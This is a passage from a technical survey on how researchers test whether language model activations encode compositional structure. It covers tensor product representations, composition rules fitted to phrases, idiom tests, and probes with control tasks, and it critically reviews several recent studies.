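To recover the agent, we need a vector whose dot product is 1 with the agent role and 0 with the patient role. The vector [1, −1] meets both conditions. Its dot products with the rows of [4, 3; 3, 1] are 4 − 3 = 1 and 3 − 1 = 2, which gives [1, 2], the vector for "dog". The same operation, called unbinding, turns [4, 1; 3, 2] into [3, 1], the vector for "man". The agent role's own vector, [1, 0], would not recover the agent here, because applying it to the first table gives [4, 3], the sum of "dog" and "man".

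This scheme is the tensor product representation, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in the late 1980s. In general,

h = f1 ⊗ r1 + f2 ⊗ r2 + … + fn ⊗ rn

If the unbinding vector uj has dot product 1 with role rj and 0 with every other role, then applying it to h leaves only fj. Such vectors exist when the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. In two dimensions, at most two roles can be independent. If we add "bites" to the first sentence with a third role, [0, 1], the table becomes [4, 3; 3, 2], and unbinding the agent gives [1, 1], which is "dog" minus "bites" and matches none of the three words. With many more dimensions, unbinding can still be accurate when the roles are not quite independent.

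A model's activation is a list, not a table, and nothing guarantees that its numbers line up with the entries of the products. Researchers therefore flatten the table into a list, written vec(…), and allow a matrix W and a constant vector b to stretch, rotate and shift it:

h = W·vec(f1 ⊗ r1 + … + fn ⊗ rn) + b

For a fixed role, the result depends linearly on the filler, so the role acts as a matrix. For "dog bites man" the equation becomes

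h = A_agent·f_dog + A_patient·f_man + b

Wattenberg and Viégas discuss this version in the form r = Ax + By, with one matrix for each position in an ordered pair. Under this rule, replacing "dog" with "cat" as agent should shift the activation by A_agent·(f_cat − f_dog), whatever the patient is. Replacing "dog" with "cat" as patient should shift it by A_patient·(f_cat − f_dog), usually in a different direction, but both shifts come from the same difference between word vectors. If "dog as agent" and "dog as patient" had unrelated vectors, we would have no reason to expect this connection.

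The version with matrices also extends to phrases inside phrases. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest computing a parent's vector from its two children's vectors as M1·c1 + M2·c2, and repeating this up the tree. The vector for a word two levels down is then multiplied by a product such as M1·M2. Since M1·M2 generally differs from M2·M1, this product depends on the word's place in the tree.

McCoy and colleagues note that all the major schemes for encoding symbols in vectors are special cases of the equation with W and b. In this family of schemes, some kind of multiplication binds fillers to roles, and addition combines the results. A good fit supports the family but does not identify the exact form of binding.

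### Operators

The third kind of rule attaches a matrix to a relation or a word. For a relation between two things with activations x and y, the equation is

y ≈ A·x + b

where A and b depend only on the relation. If x is the activation for "France" and the relation is "capital of", y should be close to the activation for "Paris". In linear relation decoding, a researcher estimates A and b from some countries and checks whether they give the right capitals for others. Wattenberg and Viégas trace the form to the "linear relational embedding" that Paccanaro and Hinton proposed in 2001, and cite work by Hernandez and colleagues from 2023 suggesting that language models use something like it. The two activations may sit at different tokens, whereas sums and role-filler products describe what a single activation contains.

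The same equation works for a modifier. "Red" gets a matrix and a constant, and the activation for "red car" is A_red·x_car + b_red. An operator can shift different nouns by different amounts, which a single added vector cannot. Suppose an adjective's matrix doubles the first number and leaves the second unchanged, with no constant. It moves [1, 2] to [2, 2], a shift of [1, 0], and [3, 1] to [6, 1], a shift of [3, 0]. The order in which operators are applied can also matter, as it should, since "a fake old painting" and "an old fake painting" mean different things.

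This extra freedom gives a quick way to tell the forms apart. Compute

D = h(red car) − h(blue car) − h(red truck) + h(blue truck)

If the rule is a sum of concepts, D is zero. D is also zero for role-filler products if the roles are simply "modifier" and "noun". If the rule is an operator, D can be anything, but the shift from "blue" to "red" must depend linearly on the noun.

For activations with 4,096 numbers, one operator contains about 16.8 million adjustable numbers. If the nouns' activations are linearly independent, the operator can fit any targets exactly for up to about 4,000 nouns. An experiment with 77 nouns would therefore give a perfect fit even if the model had memorised each phrase separately, and only a held-out filler test could distinguish memorisation from composition.

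### One fitted encoder behind several methods

Zhang and McCoy (2026) argue in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that several popular methods for studying activations work because the activations are tensor product representations underneath. To show this, they fit a single equation built from role-filler products to a model's activations and then derive these methods from it.

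Their sentences all have the form "the linguist will see the student". The subject and object come from a list of 77 occupations and the verb from a list of five, giving 77 × 77 × 5 = 29,645 sentences. They used 80% of these to fit an encoder, a small model that uses the equation with W and b to predict an activation from the pairs (linguist, subject), (see, verb) and (student, object). Training adjusted the word vectors, the role vectors, W and b to minimize the squared error.

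On unseen sentences, the encoder explained between 0.90 and 0.94 of the variance in three sentence-embedding models, which are trained to turn a whole sentence into one vector for uses such as search. For language models, Zhang and McCoy used the last layer's activation at the full stop. The encoder explained 0.64 of the variance in OLMo-2-13B, 0.71 in Qwen3-8B and 0.74 in GPT-OSS-20B. Zhang and McCoy suggest that these scores are lower because the language models weren't trained to summarise a sentence in that activation.

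The part of a language model's activation that an encoder leaves unexplained may matter a great deal to the model or hardly at all. Zhang and McCoy also fitted encoders to small recurrent networks that copy or reverse lists of six numbers, where they could feed the encoder's output to the rest of the network in place of the real activation. For one network that reversed lists, the encoder explained only 0.83 of the variance, but the network still produced the right list every time.

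From the same encoders they then built their own versions of four existing methods.

- **Analogies.** Ordinarily, one predicts the activation of "the lawyer will see the patient" by adding and subtracting the activations of three other sentences. Zhang and McCoy needed only one sentence's activation, because the encoder supplied the difference between "doctor" and "lawyer" as subject. This picked out the right sentence from all 29,645 at least as often as the ordinary method.
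- **Probes.** Undoing W and then unbinding a role is a linear operation, so it gives a linear probe without further training. For the embedding model EmbeddingGemma, the constructed probes named the subject, verb and object correctly at least 99.8% of the time. For ModernBERT, the constructed subject probe reached 89.6%, against 99.3% for a trained one.
- **Sparse autoencoders.** These networks rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a learned dictionary. Zhang and McCoy built one with a feature for each word in each role, such as "actor as subject". It recovered an average of 0.96 of the variance.
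- **Activation patching.** The encoder predicted how an activation would change if the subject were a different word, and this prediction replaced an activation from a second run of the model.

The constructed autoencoder scores higher than the encoder on the language models (0.98 of the variance against 0.64 on OLMo-2-13B), but its score is not stronger evidence for the equation. The autoencoder receives the real activation and can give each feature any positive weight, whereas the encoder receives only the three words. The dictionary does confirm Wattenberg and Viégas's prediction that a rule with one matrix per role would produce "echo" features, which are distinct vectors for the same concept in different positions.

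All of these constructions depend on how much the encoder could adjust. Zhang and McCoy used word vectors of 128 or 256 numbers for only 82 words, and role vectors of four numbers for three roles, which lets the encoder assign any vector to each word in each role. There are 77 subjects, 77 objects and five verbs, so in effect it can learn a table of 159 unrelated vectors and add three of them for each sentence. The good fit on unseen sentences is therefore evidence that subject, verb and object contribute separately. But nearly every noun in the test sentences had already appeared many times in both positions, so the fit is not evidence that "linguist as subject" is related to "linguist as object".

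This also weakens one of Zhang and McCoy's conclusions. They note that their subject and object probes use the same word vectors, and suggest that trained probes for different roles may draw on shared representations of the words. But W is flexible enough to map the same 77 word vectors to two unrelated sets, so the constructed probes could work equally well without shared representations.

### The patching result

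In the patching experiment, one prompt reads "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", and the model should continue with "linguist". The other prompt replaces "linguist" with "actor". Ordinary patching copies the activation at one layer and token from the first run into the second and measures how far the answer moves towards "linguist". Zhang and McCoy repeated this at every layer and all 14 tokens, once with real activations and once with constructed ones. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.9998 for OLMo-2-13B and higher for the other two models.

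Patching most of those places has no effect on the answer. The first "the" comes before the word that differs, so its activation is identical in both runs and patching it changes nothing at any layer. Zhang and McCoy report that the effective place is the subject in early layers and the last token in late ones. Most scores are therefore near zero and a few are high, so the correlation is high whenever both methods give high values at the same few places. It would also be high if the constructed patches had only half the effect of the real ones, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

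The average difference between the two sets of scores is more informative. For OLMo-2-13B it was 0.00098, on a scale where 1 would normally mean that the answer has moved all the way. Suppose, as a rough worst case, that only one token in 14 matters at each layer and that all the disagreement occurs there. The average difference at those tokens would then be 14 × 0.00098, or about 0.014. If the constructed patches had half the proper effect, it would be about 0.5. The inactive places do inflate the correlation, but they cannot explain the agreement. (Errors on individual prompts could still cancel if the scores are averages over many prompts, as they are in Zhang and McCoy's plots.)

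The constructed patches work, but it is less clear that they work because of roles. In the early layers, the activation at the subject's token mostly reflects the word, so changing "actor" to "linguist" there is close to changing the input. In the late layers, the model is about to produce its answer at the last token, and the patch may simply replace one answer with another. A table with a separate vector for each noun as subject would predict both results. A more demanding experiment would exchange the roles, turning "the linguist will see the student" into "the student will see the linguist", and score only the places where ordinary patching has an effect. As a control, it could add the difference between "linguist" and "actor" as object instead of as subject. If the model uses roles, adding that difference should not have the same effect.

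### What the fixed template leaves open

In all these sentences, the subject is the second word, the first noun and the agent, so a good fit cannot show which of these properties the role called "subject" stands for. McCoy and colleagues fitted encoders to activations at the full stop in seven language models, using sentences that included passives and subordinate clauses. Roles that counted a word's position from both ends of the sentence predicted these activations much better than roles based on grammar. At the full stop, at least, the activations seem to encode mainly word order. A test of whether activations encode who helped whom therefore needs passives, so that the agent sometimes comes last.

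The template also leaves out any case where one word changes what another contributes. A person with any of the occupations can sensibly see, help, visit, teach or call a person with any other, and the sentences contain no adjectives, negations or phrases inside phrases. An additive rule is most likely to work on sentences like these.

Zhang and McCoy did run one experiment on which a table of unrelated vectors should do poorly. In an appendix, they refitted the encoder after removing every sentence that had one of seven nouns, such as "professor", as subject, or one of seven others, such as "engineer", as object. The encoder had seen "professor" as object but not as subject, and had to predict the unseen pairing. On the 5,145 sentences with at least one held-out pairing, it explained an average of 0.951 of the variance, compared with 0.973 on sentences with only pairings it had seen.

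This is the best evidence in the paper that the two versions of a word are related, but the experiment covered only the three embedding models and measured only variance explained, which can hide failures. In the matching experiment on lists of numbers, the variance explained for one copying network fell from 0.96 to 0.90, while the share of lists it copied correctly fell from 99.9% to 82.3%. The experiment also lacks a comparison with a plain sum of words. If an embedding depends mostly on which words are present, a bag of concepts could predict most of the embedding of a sentence with "professor" as subject without recording the role at all. Zhang and McCoy's probes show that the embeddings do record the role, but not whether the encoder predicts it correctly for unfamiliar pairings. Fitting a plain sum to the same sentences, and then unbinding the subject from the encoder's predictions,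 would answer both questions.

A difference of 0.02 between familiar and unfamiliar pairings is also hard to interpret because two fits can differ by 0.07. For EmbeddingGemma, the encoder explained 0.916 of the variance on unseen sentences in the main experiment. In the appendix, with the same settings and fewer training sentences, it explained 0.988 on familiar pairings.

### Choosing a form in advance

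A tester can largely choose the equation from the language alone. A plain sum ignores word order, so it can serve only as a baseline if the activations have to distinguish "the doctor helped the lawyer" from "the lawyer helped the doctor". A sum may be enough for "red car", since a red car is both red and a car. But a fake gun is not a gun, so "fake" has to change what the noun contributes, which makes an operator applied to the noun a more natural first guess.

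| Form | What it rules out | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of concepts | Any effect of arrangement | Sentences with the same words in different roles have clearly different activations |
| Separate vector for each word in each role | Any effect of one word on another's contribution | Changing the agent shifts the activation differently when the patient changes |
| Role-filler products with short vectors | The same, and unrelated vectors for one word in two roles | Predictions fail for a familiar word in a new role |
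| Operator for each modifier | Any effect of the noun that is not linear | Predictions fail for nouns left out of the fitting |

Roles must also be chosen carefully. For networks that reverse lists, McCoy and colleagues found that roles counting from the right fit well and roles counting from the left fit poorly, though either could in principle record the whole list. Counting from both ends fit best, but it includes the other two schemes, so this result does not show that the networks track both positions. Adding roles does not always improve the fit, since a scheme that described each letter by its two neighbours had 729 roles and fit worse than counting from both ends, which had 21.

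The length of the word vectors affects how strong a claim a role-filler equation can support. If the vectors for 77 subjects and 77 objects have only 20 numbers each, the encoder can't give every subject-object pairing an arbitrary vector. But if the vectors are too short, the equation may miss structure that exists.

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) shows the effect of vector length in a small transformer trained on the board game Othello. The model's activations record whether each of the 64 squares is empty, holds a piece of the current player or holds one of the opponent's. Separate linear probes for the squares read this with 99% accuracy, using 98,304 parameters. A probe built from square vectors and colour vectors was as accurate with 56,582. But when the square vectors had 64 numbers, one for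 each square, this probe appeared to learn the same thing as the separate probes, only written differently. The version with 52 numbers is better evidence that the squares share structure, though 52 is not much less than 64.

McCoy and colleagues tested whether a flexible encoder can appear to find a composition rule where none exists. They built a network that stored an unrelated random vector for each pairing of a letter and a position, so it had no general rule for combining them. Their encoder fitted the network well on the pairings it was trained on but failed completely on withheld ones.

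An encoder can also miss a rule that is there. For three language models, the paper's encoder at first scored 0.00 on examples with five withheld pairings. Adding a penalty that pushed the encoder to use fewer dimensions raised the scores to between 0.86 and 0.90. The models had not changed, so the zeros came from a failure of the encoder, not from the lack of a rule for combining words with positions. The strength of the penalty was chosen on one set of withheld pairings, and the final test was run on another. A tester who tunes an encoder this way needs to set aside both sets before fitting anything.

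## Predicting a phrase's activation from the activations of its parts

The most direct way to test a composition rule is to use it to predict a phrase's activation from the activations of its parts. Given the activations of "red" and "car", a correct rule should return something close to the model's activation for "red car". But a rule can also come close for reasons unrelated to composition, so a small error is weak evidence without baselines.

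### The procedure

1. Choose the phrases, and divide each phrase x into two parts, a and b.
2. Choose a layer and the vector that stands for each text, such as the activation at its last token or the average over all its tokens. Decide whether the model reads each part alone or inside the phrase.
3. Choose a form for the rule f and fit it on most of the phrases.
4. Apply the fitted rule to the remaining phrases and measure its average error.
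5. Measure the error of baselines that compose nothing.

If h(x) is the activation of x, the error over N test phrases is

E = (1/N) · Σ d(h(x), f(h(a), h(b)))

where d is a distance. Most researchers use either squared distance or cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors.

Suppose the rule is plain addition, so that there is nothing to fit, and the test has two phrases with these invented activations:

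| Phrase | First part | Second part | Prediction | Actual activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red car | [4, 2] | [6, −1] | [10, 1] | [10, 2] |
| blue truck | [4, −2] | [6, 1] | [10, −1] | [10, −2] |

The cosine between prediction and activation is 0.995 for both phrases, so E is 0.0048. But even a rule that ignores its input and always returns [10, 0] has a cosine of 0.981, because the two activations point in nearly the same direction. Real activations also often lie in a narrow cone, a tendency known as anisotropy.

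One can correct for this by also measuring each prediction's distance from the activation of a different phrase, and dividing the real error by this control error. The prediction for "red car" has a cosine distance of 0.0438 from the activation of "blue truck", so the ratio is 0.0048/0.0438, or about 0.11. The constant rule has a ratio of 1, since its output is equally far from both phrases' activations. With squared distance, the usual baseline is the average activation, here [10, 0], which has a squared error of 4. The tested rule has a squared error of 1, so it explains 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 of the variance.

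The other essential baselines predict a phrase's activation by copying the first part's activation, copying the second part's, or adding the two. If a fitted rule does no better than copying, it shows only that the phrase's activation resembles that of one of its parts. Some test phrases should also contain words that were not used to fit the rule.

### Early measurements

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, proposed a measure of this kind, called tree reconstruction error. The tester chooses a rule, such as addition, and an optimiser searches for the part vectors that bring the rule's outputs closest to the activations of the whole phrases. These vectors replace the parts' activations from the model, and the score is the error that remains. The encoders that Zhang and McCoy fitted to whole sentences also learn their word vectors in this way.

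The method works even where the parts have no activations of their own, because the optimiser chooses a vector for each part. But if "gravy" occurs only in "gravy train", the optimiser can give it whatever vector is left after subtracting "train" from the phrase, and the fit is perfect whether or not the phrase is compositional. Each part therefore has to occur in several expressions.

A system that represents almost nothing can also have low error. Andreas trained 100 pairs of small networks, in which a speaker described two coloured shapes to a listener with a string of characters. Languages with lower error tended to have a smaller performance gap between familiar and new objects (a correlation of 0.50), but they also tended to earn lower rewards overall (0.57). Many of them were trivial, since a speaker that always sends the same message has a perfectly regular language. Some languages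 with high error also worked well on new objects, so low error was not necessary for generalisation.

Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, ran the test on language models at a much larger scale. They took 823,000 phrases from a collection of English texts with syntax trees, and used the trees to split each phrase into parts. "Green eggs and ham", for example, becomes "green eggs" and "and ham". They tested BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which process text in both directions and have a summary token at the start, and GPT-2, which processes text from left to right. They used activations from the last layer, and represented each phrase or part either by the summary token (the last token for GPT-2) or by the average over all tokens.

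In most cases, the best rule was what they call an affine map:

h(x) ≈ α1·h(a) + α2·h(b) + β

For BERT, α1 was 12 and α2 was 20. Because each weight is a single number, the rule is far less flexible than one with a matrix for each part, and it could not have memorised 823,000 phrases. The table gives the rule's error as a fraction of the control error, along with three baselines. Lower is better, and 1 is no better than chance.

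| Model and vector | Copy left part | Copy right part | Add the parts | Affine map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, summary token | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| RoBERTa, summary token | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| DeBERTa, summary token | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| BERT, average | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| RoBERTa, average | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| DeBERTa, average | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
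| GPT-2, average | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Before the correction, DeBERTa's summary token had the highest cosine, 0.9997. But its ratio was 0.94, so the predictions were hardly closer to the right phrase than to a random one. The constant β probably captured the direction that all the activations share, like the rule that always returns [10, 0].

For the other models, the affine map predicts the phrase with some accuracy, but copying the right-hand part does nearly as well. In these trees the right-hand part is often most of the phrase, as when "of" combines with a noun phrase of a dozen words, so much of the map's accuracy may come from the similarity between a long phrase and the same phrase without its first word. The map improves on copying most for GPT-2, at 0.35 against 0.42.

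The table omits the paper's corrected figures for GPT-2's last token because they are identical to those for BERT's summary token in every row, presumably through a copying error. The omission is unfortunate because tests of current language models usually use the last token's activation.

### Idioms

The meaning of an idiom such as "devil's advocate" doesn't follow from the meanings of its words, so its activation should lie further from a good composition rule's prediction than an ordinary phrase's activation does.

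Liu and Neubig matched idioms with ordinary phrases that had the same grammatical pattern and a similar frequency, such as "baker's town" for "devil's advocate". Three people rated about a thousand phrases from 1 (not compositional) to 3 (fully compositional). The rank correlation between their ratings and the affine map's accuracy was 0.19 for RoBERTa's summary token, 0.14 for RoBERTa's average and 0.13 for BERT's average. It was close to zero for the other five combinations of model and vector. Liu and Neubig also used the map's error to pick out the idiom from a matched pair, and were right at best 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

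Andreas had found a stronger relation with an older kind of word vector, which is the same in every context. For two-noun compounds, the correlation between error and human ratings of compositionality was −0.34. "Application form" and "polo shirt" had some of the lowest errors, and "lip service" and "nest egg" had some of the highest. But Liu and Neubig point out that more frequent phrases tend to have higher ratings in this set of ratings. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect frequency.

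Liu and Neubig conclude that the models may not distinguish compositional phrases from idioms. The test could also be at fault, because its instructions told the human raters to consider the idiomatic meaning if a phrase had two meanings, while the models read each phrase without context or that instruction. Phrase length also strongly affects the prediction error in some conditions, so the error does not depend only on meaning. Still, if a rule predicts the activations of idioms as well as those of literal phrases, its success is evidence that the activations preserve the words, not that they combine the words' meanings.

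### Homomorphism error

An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, applied a similar measure, which they call homomorphism error, to small transformers that they trained from scratch. Their data imitate SCAN, a benchmark in which a network turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the main experiments, they trained the networks on commands with up to two actions and tested them on commands with five to twelve.

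An and Du measured prediction error separately for modifiers, as in "jump twice", and sequences, as in "walk then jump". For each, they fitted a linear rule, a bilinear rule and a small neural network, and averaged the three errors. They then inserted up to 15 meaningless words, such as "foo", into the training commands. As this noise increased, accuracy on clean test commands fell from about 47% to 42%, and the modifier error rose from about 0.002 to 0.012. A curve relating accuracy to modifier error across noise levels accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.73). In a second experiment, they added the modifier error to the training objective as a penalty, and accuracy rose modestly (p = 0.023).

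The problem is how they define the activation of the whole. If h_e is the activation of "jump" and h_m that of "twice", their target for "jump twice" is

(h_e + h_m) / 2

In the penalty, the rule's inputs are the same two vectors that are averaged to give the target. The rule f(u, v) = (u + v)/2 therefore has zero error in any network, including one with random weights. The sequence error has the same flaw, because its target is the average of the two segments. In one formula for the modifier error, the rule receives only h_e, so it has to predict the activation of "twice" from that of "jump", which isn't a test of composition either.

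An and Du report nonzero errors partly because their fitted rules do not match an average. A linear rule can express an average, but a purely bilinear rule generally cannot, because doubling both of its inputs quadruples its output instead of doubling it. The errors are also unnormalized squared distances, so they depend on the size of the activations. If every activation grew by a factor of 2.45 and a linear rule's relative error stayed the same, its squared error would grow sixfold, which would be enough to produce the whole rise from 0.002 to 0.012.

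The correlation still describes these networks, in that something about their activations changes along with accuracy under noise. But noise drives both changes, accuracy varies by only about five percentage points, and any quantity that grows steadily with noise might predict accuracy about as well. An and Du also varied the number of layers from one to ten, and neither the error nor the accuracy changed much.

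The penalty result is stronger evidence because it comes from an experiment. Adding the penalty raised accuracy, at least over the five random seeds that An and Du used. It is much less clear that better composition was the reason, because any network can satisfy the penalty if the rule learns to take an average. The penalty may instead have kept the activations small or made them more uniform. Applying the same penalty to randomly paired tokens would help separate these explanations.

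The measure itself is easy to fix. The tester can run the network separately on "jump", "twice" and "jump twice", and take the phrase's activation from the last token of the third run. That activation is then not defined in terms of the parts' activations, so the rule can fail to predict it.

### Tests without a fitted rule

If a phrase's activation depends only on its parts, it should be the same in every sentence. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, test this by comparing the activations for a stretch of words inside a sentence with those the model produces when it can't attend to anything outside that stretch. They then search for the way of bracketing the sentence that makes these activations differ least, which they call the tree projection. They score the model by how much smaller the difference is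 for this bracketing than for random ones. The method doesn't need a syntax tree.

Murty and colleagues trained eight small encoders to turn sentences or nested commands into formal outputs, and seven became more tree-like during training. On two of the three datasets, the more tree-like encoders also generalised better to new combinations. The results were weaker for encoders trained only to fill in missing words, which is closer to how language models are trained. The bracketings of these encoders did not get closer to the correct syntax over time, although the datasets were small.

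A model that had memorised each phrase separately could pass this test, because its vector for "red car" might be the same in every sentence. The test therefore shows whether composition is local, but gives little evidence about whether the model combines words by a general rule. In a model that processes text from left to right, the test can detect only the influence of earlier words.

Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, looked for signs of composition in the overall shape of the activations. They generated sentences from a template with 12 variable words. In some versions they chose neighbouring words as a group, which left only six, four or three independent choices. They estimated the intrinsic dimension of the activations at the last token, which is roughly the number of coordinates needed to locate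 a point on the curved surface where the activations lie.

The intrinsic dimension was in the tens and did not grow with model size. By the end of training, it reflected how many independent choices went into meaningful sentences. The number of straight directions needed to cover the same activations was in the thousands, and reflected the superficial variety of the word strings. These results are hard to reconcile with a model that stores every sentence as an unrelated vector. But they don't rule out a bag of concepts, which would also depend on only a few independent choices.

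### Merging the parts while the model runs

Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, looked for the layer at which a model has finished combining the parts of a word or phrase. Their method, constituent-aware pooling, takes the activations of all the tokens in a word or phrase at a chosen layer and replaces them with a single vector, such as their average. The remaining layers then run on the shorter sequence. If the model already treats the word or phrase as a whole at that layer, merging its tokens should do little harm.

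They tested eight models with 124 million to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were to name the word that fits a definition, give a synonym and give a more general term. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly before the merger. The table shows the share of correct answers that four models lost on the definition task when the merger averaged the fragments of each word.

| Depth of the merger | GPT-2 large | Gemma 2B | Qwen 3B | Llama 3 8B |
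|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 24% | 12% | 25% |
| 25% | 5% | 16% | 9% | 6% |
| 75% | 3% | 31% | 4% | 3% |
| 100% | 0% | 11% | 0% | 2% |

Gemma's performance dropped more at three-quarters of its depth than near the start, while the other models improved gradually. Merging whole phrases sharply reduced performance on the synonym and general-term tasks. Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that composition is spread over the depth of the model, with no single layer integrating the parts.

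The results are evidence against a single layer at which the model combines the parts of every unit, but the losses are an uncertain measure of composition. A loss can be small even if the model hasn't combined the parts. Merging changes nothing when a word is a single token, and it does little harm near the last layer, because the model has almost finished computing its answer at the final position.

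Large losses are ambiguous too, because a model might combine a phrase at its last token and keep the separate words at the earlier ones. Averaging would then mix the combined vector with the others, and accuracy could fall even though the model had fully composed the phrase.

One of the paper's controls suggests that unfamiliar input also causes errors. A version of Llama 3 3B trained for the definition task kept 69% of its correct answers after a merger at a quarter of its depth, but only 3% when the researchers put a copy of the merged vector at each of the original positions. The copies contain the same information as the single vector, so lost information cannot explain the difference. Aljaafari and colleagues instead take this as a sign that models rely on fine detail at each token.

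In another control, they merged random groups of tokens, and the model kept 39%. They argue this shows that the losses reflect linguistic structure and not just unfamiliar input. But random groups mix unrelated words and so destroy more information, which could also explain the gap.

### When behaviour and activations disagree

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, compared what models answer with what a researcher can read from their activations. They used three tasks:

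- Does a sentence with an adjective imply the sentence without it? "The runner set a new record" implies that the runner set a record, but "the alleged thief was arrested" does not imply that a thief was.
- Does the adjective carry over to a broader category? A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal.
- Which compound is closer to the noun? A trenchcoat is a coat, but a turncoat is not.

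Twelve models from four families gave erratic answers. On the first task, Llama 2 7B scored 78 out of 100, but the version trained to follow instructions scored 18. On the third, accuracy ranged from 45% to 96%, and larger models were often worse. Tests on the activations gave steadier results. For the first two tasks, the researchers trained a linear classifier to predict the right answer from the activations. For the third, they checked whether the noun's activation was closer to that of the right compound. Both methods beat a random baseline in all the model families, and for the first two tasks the signal was usually strongest in the middle layers. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models encode compositional information reliably but do not use it consistently in their answers.

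The comparison is uneven, since the classifiers learned from thousands of labelled examples and the models had only a prompt. More importantly, a classifier could do well by recognising only the adjective, because "alleged" blocks the inference with almost any noun and "red" carries over to almost any broader category. A classifier trained on the adjective's activation alone would be the right baseline. The study shows that the activations contain information relevant to the answers, but not that a general rule produced it. Dhar and colleagues say they did not test whether the models use this information.

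### Choices that change the answer

The same test on the same model can give opposite results when the activations are taken from different tokens. In *Investigating noun-noun compound relation representations in autoregressive large language models*, Kendrick, Ormerod and colleagues (2025) looked for the relation between the nouns in compounds such as "gas lamp", a lamp that uses gas. In four models that process text from left to right, the activations reflected the relation best at the word after the compound, and next best at the second noun. Activations at the first noun also reflected it somewhat, although the model had not yet processed the second. This can only come from the relations the first noun usually has with other nouns, so it is a useful baseline.

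When a phrase's activation is an average over its tokens, a rule that predicts it from the parts can fit well even if the model does not combine them. If one part has two tokens and the other has eight, the average over the whole phrase is 0.2 times the first part's average plus 0.8 times the second's, unless context changes the tokens' activations. In Liu and Neubig's data, longer phrases fitted the affine map much better under averaging, with correlations between length and fit of 0.71 to 0.79, compared with −0.07 to 0.17 for the summary token.

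It matters just as much whether the model reads the parts separately or together. If a left-to-right model reads "red car" and the tester uses the last token's activation for both "car" and the whole phrase, the two activations are the same vector, and a rule that copies the second part predicts the phrase perfectly. Even when the tester takes the activations from different positions, a part read in context may already contain the combined meaning, so reading the parts separately is the stricter test. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, added the vectors of word fragments and compared the sums with the vectors of whole words. For Aya and Gemma 2, the sums matched the words well (after a linear transformation) even when the model had read the fragments separately, but for Llama they matched well only when it had read the fragments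 together.

Frequency matters because a model has more opportunity to store a common phrase as a unit. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (Nagar, Rawal and colleagues, 2025) tested the final outputs of embedding models on 10,000 invented compounds such as "zoodough". For Mistral's model, a linear rule predicted the invented compounds as well as real ones, with cosines of 0.925 for the invented compounds and 0.914 for the real ones. Memorised compounds therefore can't explain the result. But it doesn't show that the model combines meanings, because "zoodough" also contains the spelling of both parts, and the real compounds included some, such as "hamstring", whose meanings don't follow from their parts. To separate meaning from spelling, a tester can compare idioms with literal phrases of similar frequency, placing each in a sentence that makes the intended meaning clear.

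Changing how the error is normalised can reverse the ranking of models. When Nagar and colleagues predicted real compounds by adding the vectors of their parts, BERT had an average cosine of 0.89 and OpenAI's embedding model only 0.61. But pairs of unrelated compounds also had high cosines in BERT. BERT scored 0.29 and OpenAI's model 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how far the predictions were separated from such random pairs.

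## Reading structure with probes and testing them on unseen words

A composition rule predicts the activation of a whole from the activations of its parts. A probe works in the opposite direction and predicts a fact about the parts, such as which noun is the agent, from an activation. Probes take little compute to train and are often very accurate, but compositional structure is only one of several possible causes of high accuracy.

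### What a probe's accuracy can mean

To train a probe, a tester needs activations with known labels. Suppose the tester records one activation h for each of a thousand sentences about a doctor and a lawyer, and labels it +1 if the doctor is the agent and −1 if the doctor is the patient (the one acted on). A linear probe computes a score

s = w·h + b

where w holds one weight for each number in the activation and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the scores match the labels as closely as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The language model itself does not change. The tester then runs the probe on new sentences and counts how often the score has the right sign.

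A probe that is right 95% of the time may have found a general representation of the agent in the activations. Or the activations may only identify the words, and the probe may have learned from its training examples which words are usually agents. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out, a probe for parts of speech can learn that "walk" is a verb without using anything the model has computed about the sentence. If the agent always comes first in the data, a probe that detects only word order will score perfectly.

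### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. The tester gives every word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, then trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Since the labels are arbitrary, the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task.

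Suppose the real task is to tell nouns from verbs. For the control task, the tester labels each word by tossing a coin, so "doctor" might get heads, "lawyer" tails and "help" heads.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 94% | 62% | 32 points |
| Small neural network | 96% | 93% | 3 points |

The network is slightly more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but it could have got nearly all of that accuracy by memorising words. The linear probe's 94% is better evidence about the activations because the probe could not have scored that high by memorising.

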